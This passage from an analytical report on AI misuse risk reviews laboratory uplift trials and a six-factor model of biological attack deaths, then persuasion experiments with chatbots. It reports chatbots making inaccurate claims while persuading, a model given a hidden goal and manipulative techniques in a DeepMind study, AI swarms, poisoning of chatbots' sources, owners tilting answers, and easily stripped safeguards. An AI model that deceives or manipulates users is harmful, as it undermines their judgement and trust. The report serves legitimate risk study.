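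Unlike Hong's participants, though, most of those students had teachers. More than half of the trial participants who had only the internet learned to grow human cells, which specialists had expected to be hard because it depends on hands-on skill. Yet only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks. Basic technique seems easier to learn than the tacit-knowledge argument assumes, but getting several difficult tasks right is still hard for a beginner.

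The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a method for joining them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. That gap overstated the role of hands-on skill, because many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

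Twelve successes out of 56 is 21%, but twelve out of 29 is 41%, so the laboratory work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who got the planning right may also have been better at the laboratory work. Of the people without AI, 18% succeeded at this task, against 16% of those with it, so whatever held the AI group back held the other group back as well. The correction explains why AI failed to help at a step where a text-based assistant ought to be useful.

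Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They therefore expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the advice, not on what people did with it. No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by mid-November 2026.

Automation might make hands-on skill matter less. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. Someone could use such a laboratory without knowing how to do the work. But people built AutoDNA, prepared and restocked its supplies, and fixed some of the breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner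 notes that they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work there, or how much help a novice would get.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people, because a trained biologist might need help with only one or two steps. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a virologist's from 20% to 30%. The novice's relative gain is larger, but the virologist's chance rises by 10 percentage points and the novice's by only 0.2. Among would-be attackers, virologists would then account for most of the added risk unless novices outnumbered them by more than fifty to one.

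*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives this objection some support. The review says the size of the uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist or a veterinary researcher might fit that description.

Righetti, a senior author on the Hong trial whose GovAI report on lone attackers focused on the same kind of actor, answers the objection in a post for METR. He accepts that the trial directly tested only one threat model, but argues that it settled how well novices do without AI, which specialists had disagreed about. Future trials now have a baseline. He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, which he says will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the task is new research, and work closer to real weapons needs stricter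 oversight.

Trials are also slow. The Hong trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict anything. This would suit models that a company can restrict after release, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

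The objection also depends on who turns to AI for violence, and there is little public evidence about that. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research on militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who used several well-known chatbots for propaganda, combat operations and the design of explosives. This shows that armed groups try these tools, but not whether they could use them for biology.

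### What developers and sceptics conclude

Developers run their own trials, which are usually small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including several by Anthropic. An early laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift. In a later trial in 2025, with eight to ten people in each group, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. According to Zhang and colleagues, the later trial's tasks concerned acquiring biological weapons, and its results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

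A score 2.53 times as high does not mean an attack is 2.53 times as likely, and a group of ten people is too small for a precise estimate. Anthropic still acted on the result, but it did so under uncertainty, without having found that the models are dangerous. The Irish Times reports that by September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all expanding their biological testing and vetting the users who wanted access to advanced capabilities.

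A developer's safeguards apply only to models it still controls. RAND tested several open-weight models and found them comparable in capability to the leading models, with safeguards that were cheap and easy to remove. If the baseline includes such models, a new closed model adds less risk than its test scores suggest, even though the open-weight models raise the total risk.

Sceptics have long complained that the evidence that AI makes a biological attack more likely is thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) reviewed research on chatbots that might help plan an attack and on biological tools that might help design one. It found the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk. One of the few controlled exercises then available compared attack plans from 15 small teams, some with a chatbot and some with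 only the internet, and found no significant difference between the two groups' plans.

Later work has made some of this out of date. The Hong trial, which was large, randomised and preregistered, provides rigorous human evidence, and the trial by Zhang and colleagues makes it hard to argue that chatbots offer beginners little more than a search engine does. The AI-designed viruses show that biological tools can produce working designs, at least when experts use them. The sceptics' conclusion about immediate risk is better supported for novices in the laboratory, where the models of mid-2025 made at most a modest difference. It is much less certain for trained biologists and for the models of 2026, since neither has been tested in a comparable trial.

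## Biological misuse: from measured help to yearly probability and deaths

To turn the result of a laboratory trial into deaths per year, an analyst has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would get away with it, and what would happen after a release. Righetti does this for the lone attackers he studies, with a model that multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × spread × deaths

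"People" are those who could afford to try, sorted into three groups by education. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory with nobody interfering. Operational success is the share of those who could also do so in the real world, where they would have to obtain materials and avoid the police. Intent is the share who would spend at least a month on such a project in a given year. Spread is the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people, and the last factor is the number of deaths if it does.

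| Factor | Baseline: biology PhDs / science graduates / others | Righetti's grade for the evidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | High | Degree and wealth statistics |
| Laboratory success | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | Low | Expert survey and interviews |
| Operational success | 67% / 33% / 33% | Medium | Records of past plots |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | Low | Rates of other rare violence |
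| Spread | 20% for all | Low | Private conversations with experts |
| Deaths | 2.5 million for all | High | Natural epidemics |

### What supports each factor

The number of people comes mostly from public data. About 435,000 Americans earn a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics each year. Righetti counts 25 years' worth of these graduates, assumes that 60% of them could afford the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. That gives about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million.

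Nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic on this scale, so the estimate of deaths is based on natural epidemics. His grade of "high" seems generous, because the estimate depends heavily on how much weight he gives to a few enormous epidemics. Most of the methods he compares give an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, but the average falls to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

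He estimates the chance of operational success from how often comparable plans have worked. In one database, 10 of the 48 individuals who tried to obtain a biological weapon succeeded (21%). Two of 32 plots against American presidents at least injured their target, and 18 of 23 major heists succeeded. He uses these two rates as rough lower and upper limits. He then adjusts the rate upwards, because someone who can succeed in the laboratory is probably more competent than the average plotter.

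The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly about who could succeed in the laboratory. Some thought a biology PhD would struggle with any virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. An earlier assessment by 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people 55–75%. A larger survey implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for PhDs, and he settled on 1% and 20% for the same groups.

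Intent is even harder to estimate. Databases of past attempts suggest about 0.01 would-be attackers per million science graduates a year. If such attempts were as common as known plots to kill an American president, the rate would be about 0.1. He chose 0.03, roughly the geometric mean of the two. Some survey answers were as high as 100 per million, which he considered unreasonable. But public records may miss many cases. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, while some specialists told him the true rate was above 10 a year.

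He estimates the chance of spread by multiplying three judgements: a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads widely. The result is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He withholds the details for safety, so outsiders cannot check them.

### The sum by hand

The operational row in Righetti's summary table is confusingly labelled as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", and the overview in his appendix repeats this. In his text and detailed table, he treats the figures as success rates, with a higher rate for PhDs because they have a more believable reason to be doing such work.

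The totals support the text's description of the figures as success rates. On that reading, about 152,000 people could carry out the work in the baseline, compared with 278,000 if the figures were the share caught. His simulation gives 89,000, which is closer to the first. The baseline probability of an epidemic doesn't help choose between the readings, because both give about 0.17% a year.

Righetti's main AI scenario assumes no new safeguards and two test results. In a three-month randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. It also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. In this scenario, Righetti raises his estimates of laboratory success to 40% for PhDs, 11% for science graduates and 1% for others, and doubles his estimates of intent for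 the two groups without PhDs.

| Group and scenario | Succeed in the laboratory | Also succeed operationally | Expected releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs, baseline | 30,000 | 20,100 | 0.0060 |
| Science graduates, baseline | 200,000 | 66,000 | 0.0020 |
| Others, baseline | 200,000 | 66,000 | 0.0007 |
| Biology PhDs, with AI | 60,000 | 40,200 | 0.0121 |
| Science graduates, with AI | 2,200,000 | 726,000 | 0.0436 |
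| Others, with AI | 2,000,000 | 660,000 | 0.0132 |

The baseline rows add up to 0.0087 releases a year, or about one every 115 years. A fifth of releases become epidemics, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.17%. The AI rows add up to 0.0688 releases a year, which gives 1.4%. Reading the operational row as the share caught would give 2.4%, which is much further from Righetti's simulated 1.05% than 1.4% is.

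His report also gives three different operational success rates for people without PhDs: 33% in the summary table, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in the text. The sum for the AI scenario is 1.1% with the lowest rate and 2.0% with the highest.

The scenario describes a possible future system. A gain of 10 points is at the very top of the confidence interval from the largest laboratory trial so far, which tested mid-2025 models.

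### Why the simulation gives different figures

Righetti gives each factor a range instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. His headline figures, 0.15% a year in the baseline and 1.05% with AI, are the medians of these results.

A median can be far below the average when a few results are very large. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people. The median is 1 million and the average is 3.7 million. Some of Righetti's central values, including the 2.5 million deaths, are averages, so multiplying them tends to give a higher answer than the simulation's median. For example, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports a median of 2,000.

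He describes the increase from AI as a rise from 2,000 to 14,000 expected deaths a year. "Expected" normally refers to an average, but these figures are medians, so on his own assumptions they probably understate expected deaths. His intervals allow a rough conversion if the results are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The average is then the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. His intervals imply a σ of about 1.67, so the averages would be about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and 57,000 with AI.

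Righetti's 90% intervals are very wide. The yearly probability ranges from 0.02% to 1.4% in the baseline and from 0.15% to about 13% in the AI scenario. Deaths range from about 150 to 35,000 in the baseline and from 1,200 to 305,000 in the AI scenario. Much of the uncertainty, such as how many people want to start an epidemic, affects both estimates in the same direction, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference in this scenario.

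He also converts the 12,000 additional deaths into money. At $8.75 million per death, a figure based on American government practice, they come to about $105 billion a year, which he rounds to $100 billion. His appendix lists another value, $3 million, which draws on data from poorer countries and would give $36 billion. The choice between the two values is a value judgement, since the number of deaths is the same in both cases.

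### Where the rise comes from

Making the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes to the sum by hand:

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Other people's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.81% |
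| Intent doubles among people without PhDs | 1.38% |

Nearly half of the total rise appears in the last row, although that share depends on the order of the rows. Righetti doubles intent because people who hear that AI has improved their chances may be more willing to try. That is plausible, but a laboratory trial cannot test it. Some of his reviewers left intent unchanged, and one called raising it too speculative. Without the doubling, the probability with AI is about 0.8%, still nearly five times the baseline.

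The operational success rates stay the same, even though the scenario includes AI help with planning. Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. AI improves the plans, but it also gets less capable people through the laboratory stage, and they are more likely to make mistakes later.

The main source of risk also changes. PhDs account for 70% of the baseline probability but only 18% of the probability with AI. In this model, critics who want uplift trials to recruit trained biologists are therefore right about the baseline. Novices become the main source of risk only if AI helps them a great deal.

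Because the factors multiply, changing two of them can matter far more than changing one. In Righetti's simulations, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of intent rises to one per million. If both rise, the median exceeds 100,000.

He also models a worse scenario in which AI helps find a more dangerous virus. The yearly probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but the median rises to 52,000 deaths a year, mainly because he assumes an average epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

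### How long attackers keep trying

Laboratory success also depends on persistence. Righetti estimated this from past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters. As a rough check, he looked at how quickly people abandon diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. He concluded that about half of attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. Of 1,000 people who tried for a month, about 320 would still be trying after three months, 160 after six months and 80 after a year.

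The median survey respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. These figures can be combined with the dropout rates:

- 160 people stop between three and six months: 160 × 0.8% = 1.3 successes.
- 80 people stop between six months and a year: 80 × 3.5% = 2.8 successes.
- 80 people continue for at least a year: 80 × 7% = 5.6 successes.

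The total is about 10 successes per 1,000 people, which matches Righetti's 1%. More than half of them come from the 80 most persistent people. If AI let beginners do in three months what now takes a year, all 320 people who lasted three months would have a 7% chance of success. That would produce about 22 successes, even though nobody tried for longer. But AI that only helped people in their tenth month would reach very few attackers.

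The survey respondents may have underestimated beginners. In the trial of mid-2025 models, about 7% of the people without AI completed the core tasks in only eight weeks, although they were given a laboratory and did not have to link the tasks together.

Perseverance also raises a problem for the AI scenario. Participants in a trial have a laboratory, a budget and a financial reason to carry on for three months, but most attackers would have given up by then. If only a third of them last that long, a 10-point gain in the trial would average about three points across everyone who starts. Righetti applies all 10 points to the whole group. Using three points for science graduates would reduce the hand-calculated result from 1.4% to about 0.8%, with intent still doubled. However, an encouraging chatbot might keep people trying for longer, which his model does not include.

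### What the reviewers estimated

Righetti paid six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts) to make their own estimates. Their combined median for the yearly probability rose from 0.1% in the baseline to 0.6% with AI, and their median for deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Both AI figures are lower than his but well within his intervals.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasons, and people who have seen a number tend to stay near it. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same factor did not overlap. One reviewer could not see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people believed.

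### Asking forecasters directly

An analyst can also ask people for the final probability directly instead of multiplying factors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

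The survey also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and if the law also required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the experts' judgement, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This forecast assumes the safeguards work as described, and nobody has yet tested them against an actual attacker.

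The survey's 0.3% and Righetti's 0.15% refer to different events, though the figures look close. He counts epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, so his figure includes smaller outbreaks than the survey's. The survey includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states or large groups, which he leaves out. The first difference raises his figure relative to the survey's and the second lowers it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

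The two studies are not independent either. Righetti helped run the survey and used its answers in his model. The institute also recommended his five superforecaster reviewers because they had answered the survey well. The studies' similar results therefore provide less confirmation than similar results from two separate teams would.

### From test scores to risk

The survey's question about the virology test directly turns a benchmark score into a probability, but later events exposed a weakness in it. Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast would put the median expert's risk estimate at 1.5% from then on.

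That reading is probably wrong. The experts may have assumed that a model with such a score could also guide a beginner through laboratory work, but the trial of mid-2025 models found no significant benefit of that kind. If models reach the score before they gain the other abilities people expected with it, the estimate should change less. The experts' answers also seem inconsistent. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI did well on the exam and at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, although the second is a far more direct danger. The gap is small and may be noise, but it suggests that the survey is too imprecise to rank such scenarios finely.

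Other researchers have tried to connect scores to particular steps of an attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which experts used results from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. SaferAI, the non-profit that ran the pilot, later applied the method to nine models of cyberattack. Estimating one step at a time makes it easier to see why an expert thinks a score matters. But experts still have to judge how a score relates to a step, and there have been far fewer real biological attacks than cyberattacks to check those judgements against.

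Righetti avoids part of this problem by starting from a laboratory trial with people, which measures his second factor much more directly than an exam does. He still has to combine the result with the other factors to estimate the number of deaths.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that figures like 0.15% look like measurements when they are mostly guesses. Righetti acknowledges that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions with similar models. He also cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, that past events are little help in checking predictions about rare ones. He replies that companies and governments have to decide about safeguards anyway, and that stating explicit numbers makes clear where they disagree. This is persuasive if readers also see the intervals, because 0.15% alone doesn't show that the interval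 for his baseline runs from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 70 a year.

Another worry is that errors multiply along with the factors, and one reviewer said the process seemed likely to "compound any errors in estimation". Suppose each of six estimates is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 15 (3 to the power of √6). If all six err in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 729 (3 to the power of 6). An analyst who is generally too alarmed or too relaxed could come closer to the second case. Asking for a single overall probability does not remove these errors, since the forecaster still makes the same judgements informally. Righetti therefore asked his reviewers for both the separate estimates and an overall probability, and their overall figures mostly stayed close to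 what the model implied.

The most serious objection is that attackers adapt. Engineers developed this kind of risk assessment for machines, which do not change their behavior in response to safety measures. Brown and Cox argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* (2010) that attackers gather information and choose their methods accordingly. A person who learns that one AI model refuses to help may switch to another, or give up on biology and use explosives. Interest in a method can also come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

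His model accounts for this only by doubling intent in the AI scenario. He suggests that future models let intent depend on the chance of success. Until they do, the comparison between his two scenarios is more trustworthy than either probability alone. If intent is ten times lower than he thinks in every group, both probabilities fall by about a factor of ten, but AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. The comparison fails if AI changes intent by much more or much less than he assumes. Laboratory trials cannot narrow that uncertainty, but government agencies with private records of foiled and abandoned plots may be able to.

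## Information manipulation: who attacks, how, and how persuasive AI is

Manipulating public opinion requires a message, an audience, and some effect on that audience. AI offers each kind of actor something different because they start with different resources. A foreign state can pay for writers but often has no accounts that local voters trust. A political party has volunteers and lists of phone numbers, and most of what it does to win votes is legal. A paid operator, like the contractor with five thousand fake accounts, sells reach to clients who want to stay hidden. The companies that own social media platforms and chatbots already have an audience of millions.

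### Six ways to use AI

| Mechanism | Earlier practice | What AI changes | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper content | Staff write every post and leaflet | One person can produce thousands of versions in many languages | Getting anyone to read them |
| One-to-one persuasion | Canvassers and phone banks | One chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once | Getting people to start talking and carry on |
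| Coordinated false accounts | Shift workers play invented people, or simple bots repeat a text | Agents keep each character consistent and adapt to replies | Passing platforms' checks and gaining followers |
| Forged audio and video | Impressionists and skilled editors | Imitating a real voice or face takes little skill | Spreading the forgery before someone exposes it |
| Seeding chatbots' sources | Web pages written to rank high in search results | A chatbot may repeat the claim in its own words | Getting the chatbot to use the pages |
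| An owner tilting the answers | A newspaper owner sets the editorial line | Each user gets a private answer | Keeping the tilt secret |

AI has been able to write persuasively for some time. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites an earlier review by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments. The review found that AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. If a chatbot is only as persuasive as a human writer, propagandists benefit mainly from producing more messages at lower cost.

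AI's ability to hold conversations is a bigger change. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that campaigns that tailored their messages had to profile voters and write for each group, and that the voters couldn't reply. Talking to voters individually required a worker or volunteer for every conversation.

False accounts could post in large numbers and also hold conversations. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a coordinated group of AI agents that keep somewhat persistent identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to responses, and pursue an influence goal with some independence. Human operators who use a chatbot to help run their accounts don't meet this definition. The contractor's accounts would become a swarm if the software detected that posts about bus fares were getting replies in one town and shifted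 the other accounts to that subject without human approval. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that such agents could mimic human social dynamics. A reader might then mistake their agreement for local opinion. The components already exist, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

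Forged audio and video supply false evidence instead of an argument. A forged recording of a candidate taking a bribe could change votes even if the forger has no debating skill. Once people know such forgeries exist, a candidate caught on a real recording can call it fake.

Someone can spread a false claim through chatbots without having an audience of their own. They publish the claim on many pages and wait for a chatbot to find them when a user asks about the subject. Search engine spam works in a similar way, but a search user normally sees the name of the site before reading the claim. A chatbot may mix the claim with true statements from reliable newspapers.

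A chatbot's owner can change its answers directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for. That would give suppliers influence even if every campaign had equal access to the models. The concern predates today's chatbots. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested how persuasive a voice assistant's answers were on 1,138 American voters. Outsiders who suspect a model of bias have to ask it the same questions many times, because they can't see what it tells other people.

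The large experiments all concern one-to-one conversation, so there is much less evidence about how well the other mechanisms work.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical trial, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign some of them to a chatbot that argues for the statement, and others to a control group that chats about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again. Suppose the average rises from 50 to 61 in the first group and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The persuasive effect is 11 − 2 = 9 points, because people would have moved 2 points without hearing the argument.

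Researchers often call these percentage points, but an effect of 9 points is an average shift, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved 9 points, or one person in ten might have moved 90. Someone who goes from 20 to 29 is still opposed. To see whether an effect lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four chatbots with videos of human advocates. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chats could last more than eight minutes, so any difference in persuasiveness could come from the extra time as well as from AI.

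### The trials of 2025

In late summer 2024, Lin and colleagues asked more than 2,300 Americans to chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts, and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the candidate the model supported rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually achieves. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

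People who initially opposed a candidate moved more than existing supporters. Published accounts disagree about which chatbot persuaded voters more. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a shift of almost 4 points for the pro-Trump model and 2.3 points for the pro-Harris one. It adds that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

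Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effect in Massachusetts reached double digits, perhaps because people had weaker opinions about the proposal than about Harris and Trump.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of trials, in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues for an average of nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit from interaction. The larger trials are probably the better guide to long conversations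 full of facts, where the advantage would be easiest to see.

### AI against skilled people

Neither of these trials could show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person who has a strong reason to win. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants spent a median of 14 minutes messaging a human or an AI model about one of ten British policy proposals, without being told which they were talking to.

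The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to AI, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the model and see what it would have said in their place.

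| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The two rows for debaters compare them with different sets of AI conversations. Against the AI conversations from the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. Their own effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

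AI also persuaded more people to switch sides. Among those who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

The fourth experiment compared donations won by Claude Opus 4.6 with those won by 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by 21.3p, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6p.

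The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p gap between canvassers and AI is much more certain. Most of that gap came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI.

The canvassers also cost £140 an hour, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute conversation. A campaign might therefore choose a chatbot even if it were no more persuasive than a person.

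### What makes AI persuasive

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models' factual claims, meaning checkable statements whether true or false, fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Groups of human and AI persuaders that made more claims were generally more persuasive. But because the restriction changed message length and speed as well, the experiment can't completely separate their effects from the effect of the number of claims.

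The 2025 trials provide another kind of evidence, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the models' instructions and training:

| Change | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, instead of one thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several possible replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
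| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

In the second row, the researchers trained another model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. The system then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. The Llama model is open-weight, so a paid operator could use it without going through a leading company's system or its safeguards.

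Personalisation matters less than many people fear. The researchers put users' opinions into the prompt and trained models on personal information, but the gain never exceeded 1 point. Argyle and colleagues also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Other studies have found larger effects. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) cite one in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better. They suggest the disagreement comes partly from different definitions of personalisation.

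### What happens to accuracy

In the 2025 trials, changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. It would make six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation (29.7% of 22.1), compared with about one (16% of 5.6) in an average conversation.

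The false claims don't seem to cause the extra persuasion. Telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive than telling it to use facts. A model may just make more mistakes when it produces many claims quickly. An attacker therefore gains no clear advantage from either lying or being accurate in a single conversation. In the 2026 trials, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was giving them false information.

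Vargiu and Nai report that the models in Lin's trials made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, although all had instructions to stick to the facts.

### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions and getting them to act seem to require different methods. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI model about one of eight real petitions. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Unlike points on an opinion scale, these percentage points represent people.

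The chatbot changed opinions most when it was instructed to use facts, but those instructions produced the smallest gain in signatures, 16.2 percentage points. A mixture of methods, including emotional appeals and help with planning the next step, produced a gain of 23.7 points.

Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. A party may therefore be able to use AI to turn out its own supporters even if it converts none of its opponents, though voting takes much more effort than signing a petition. Studies that measure only opinions would miss this effect.

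### Persuasion and manipulation

Most of these trials measure persuasion, which is any attempt, honest or not, to change what someone believes or does. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, define manipulation as the part of persuasion that works by getting around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this definition, a chatbot that invents a crime wave is attempting to manipulate people even if nobody believes it. Openly supporting a candidate with accurate reasons is persuasion but not manipulation, even when it moves people by 15 points.

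They also distinguish the harm of the process, which undermines someone's judgement, from the harm of the outcome, such as a bad investment. A threat model needs to cover both, because an AI model can attempt manipulation often and rarely succeed.

Nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, it had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

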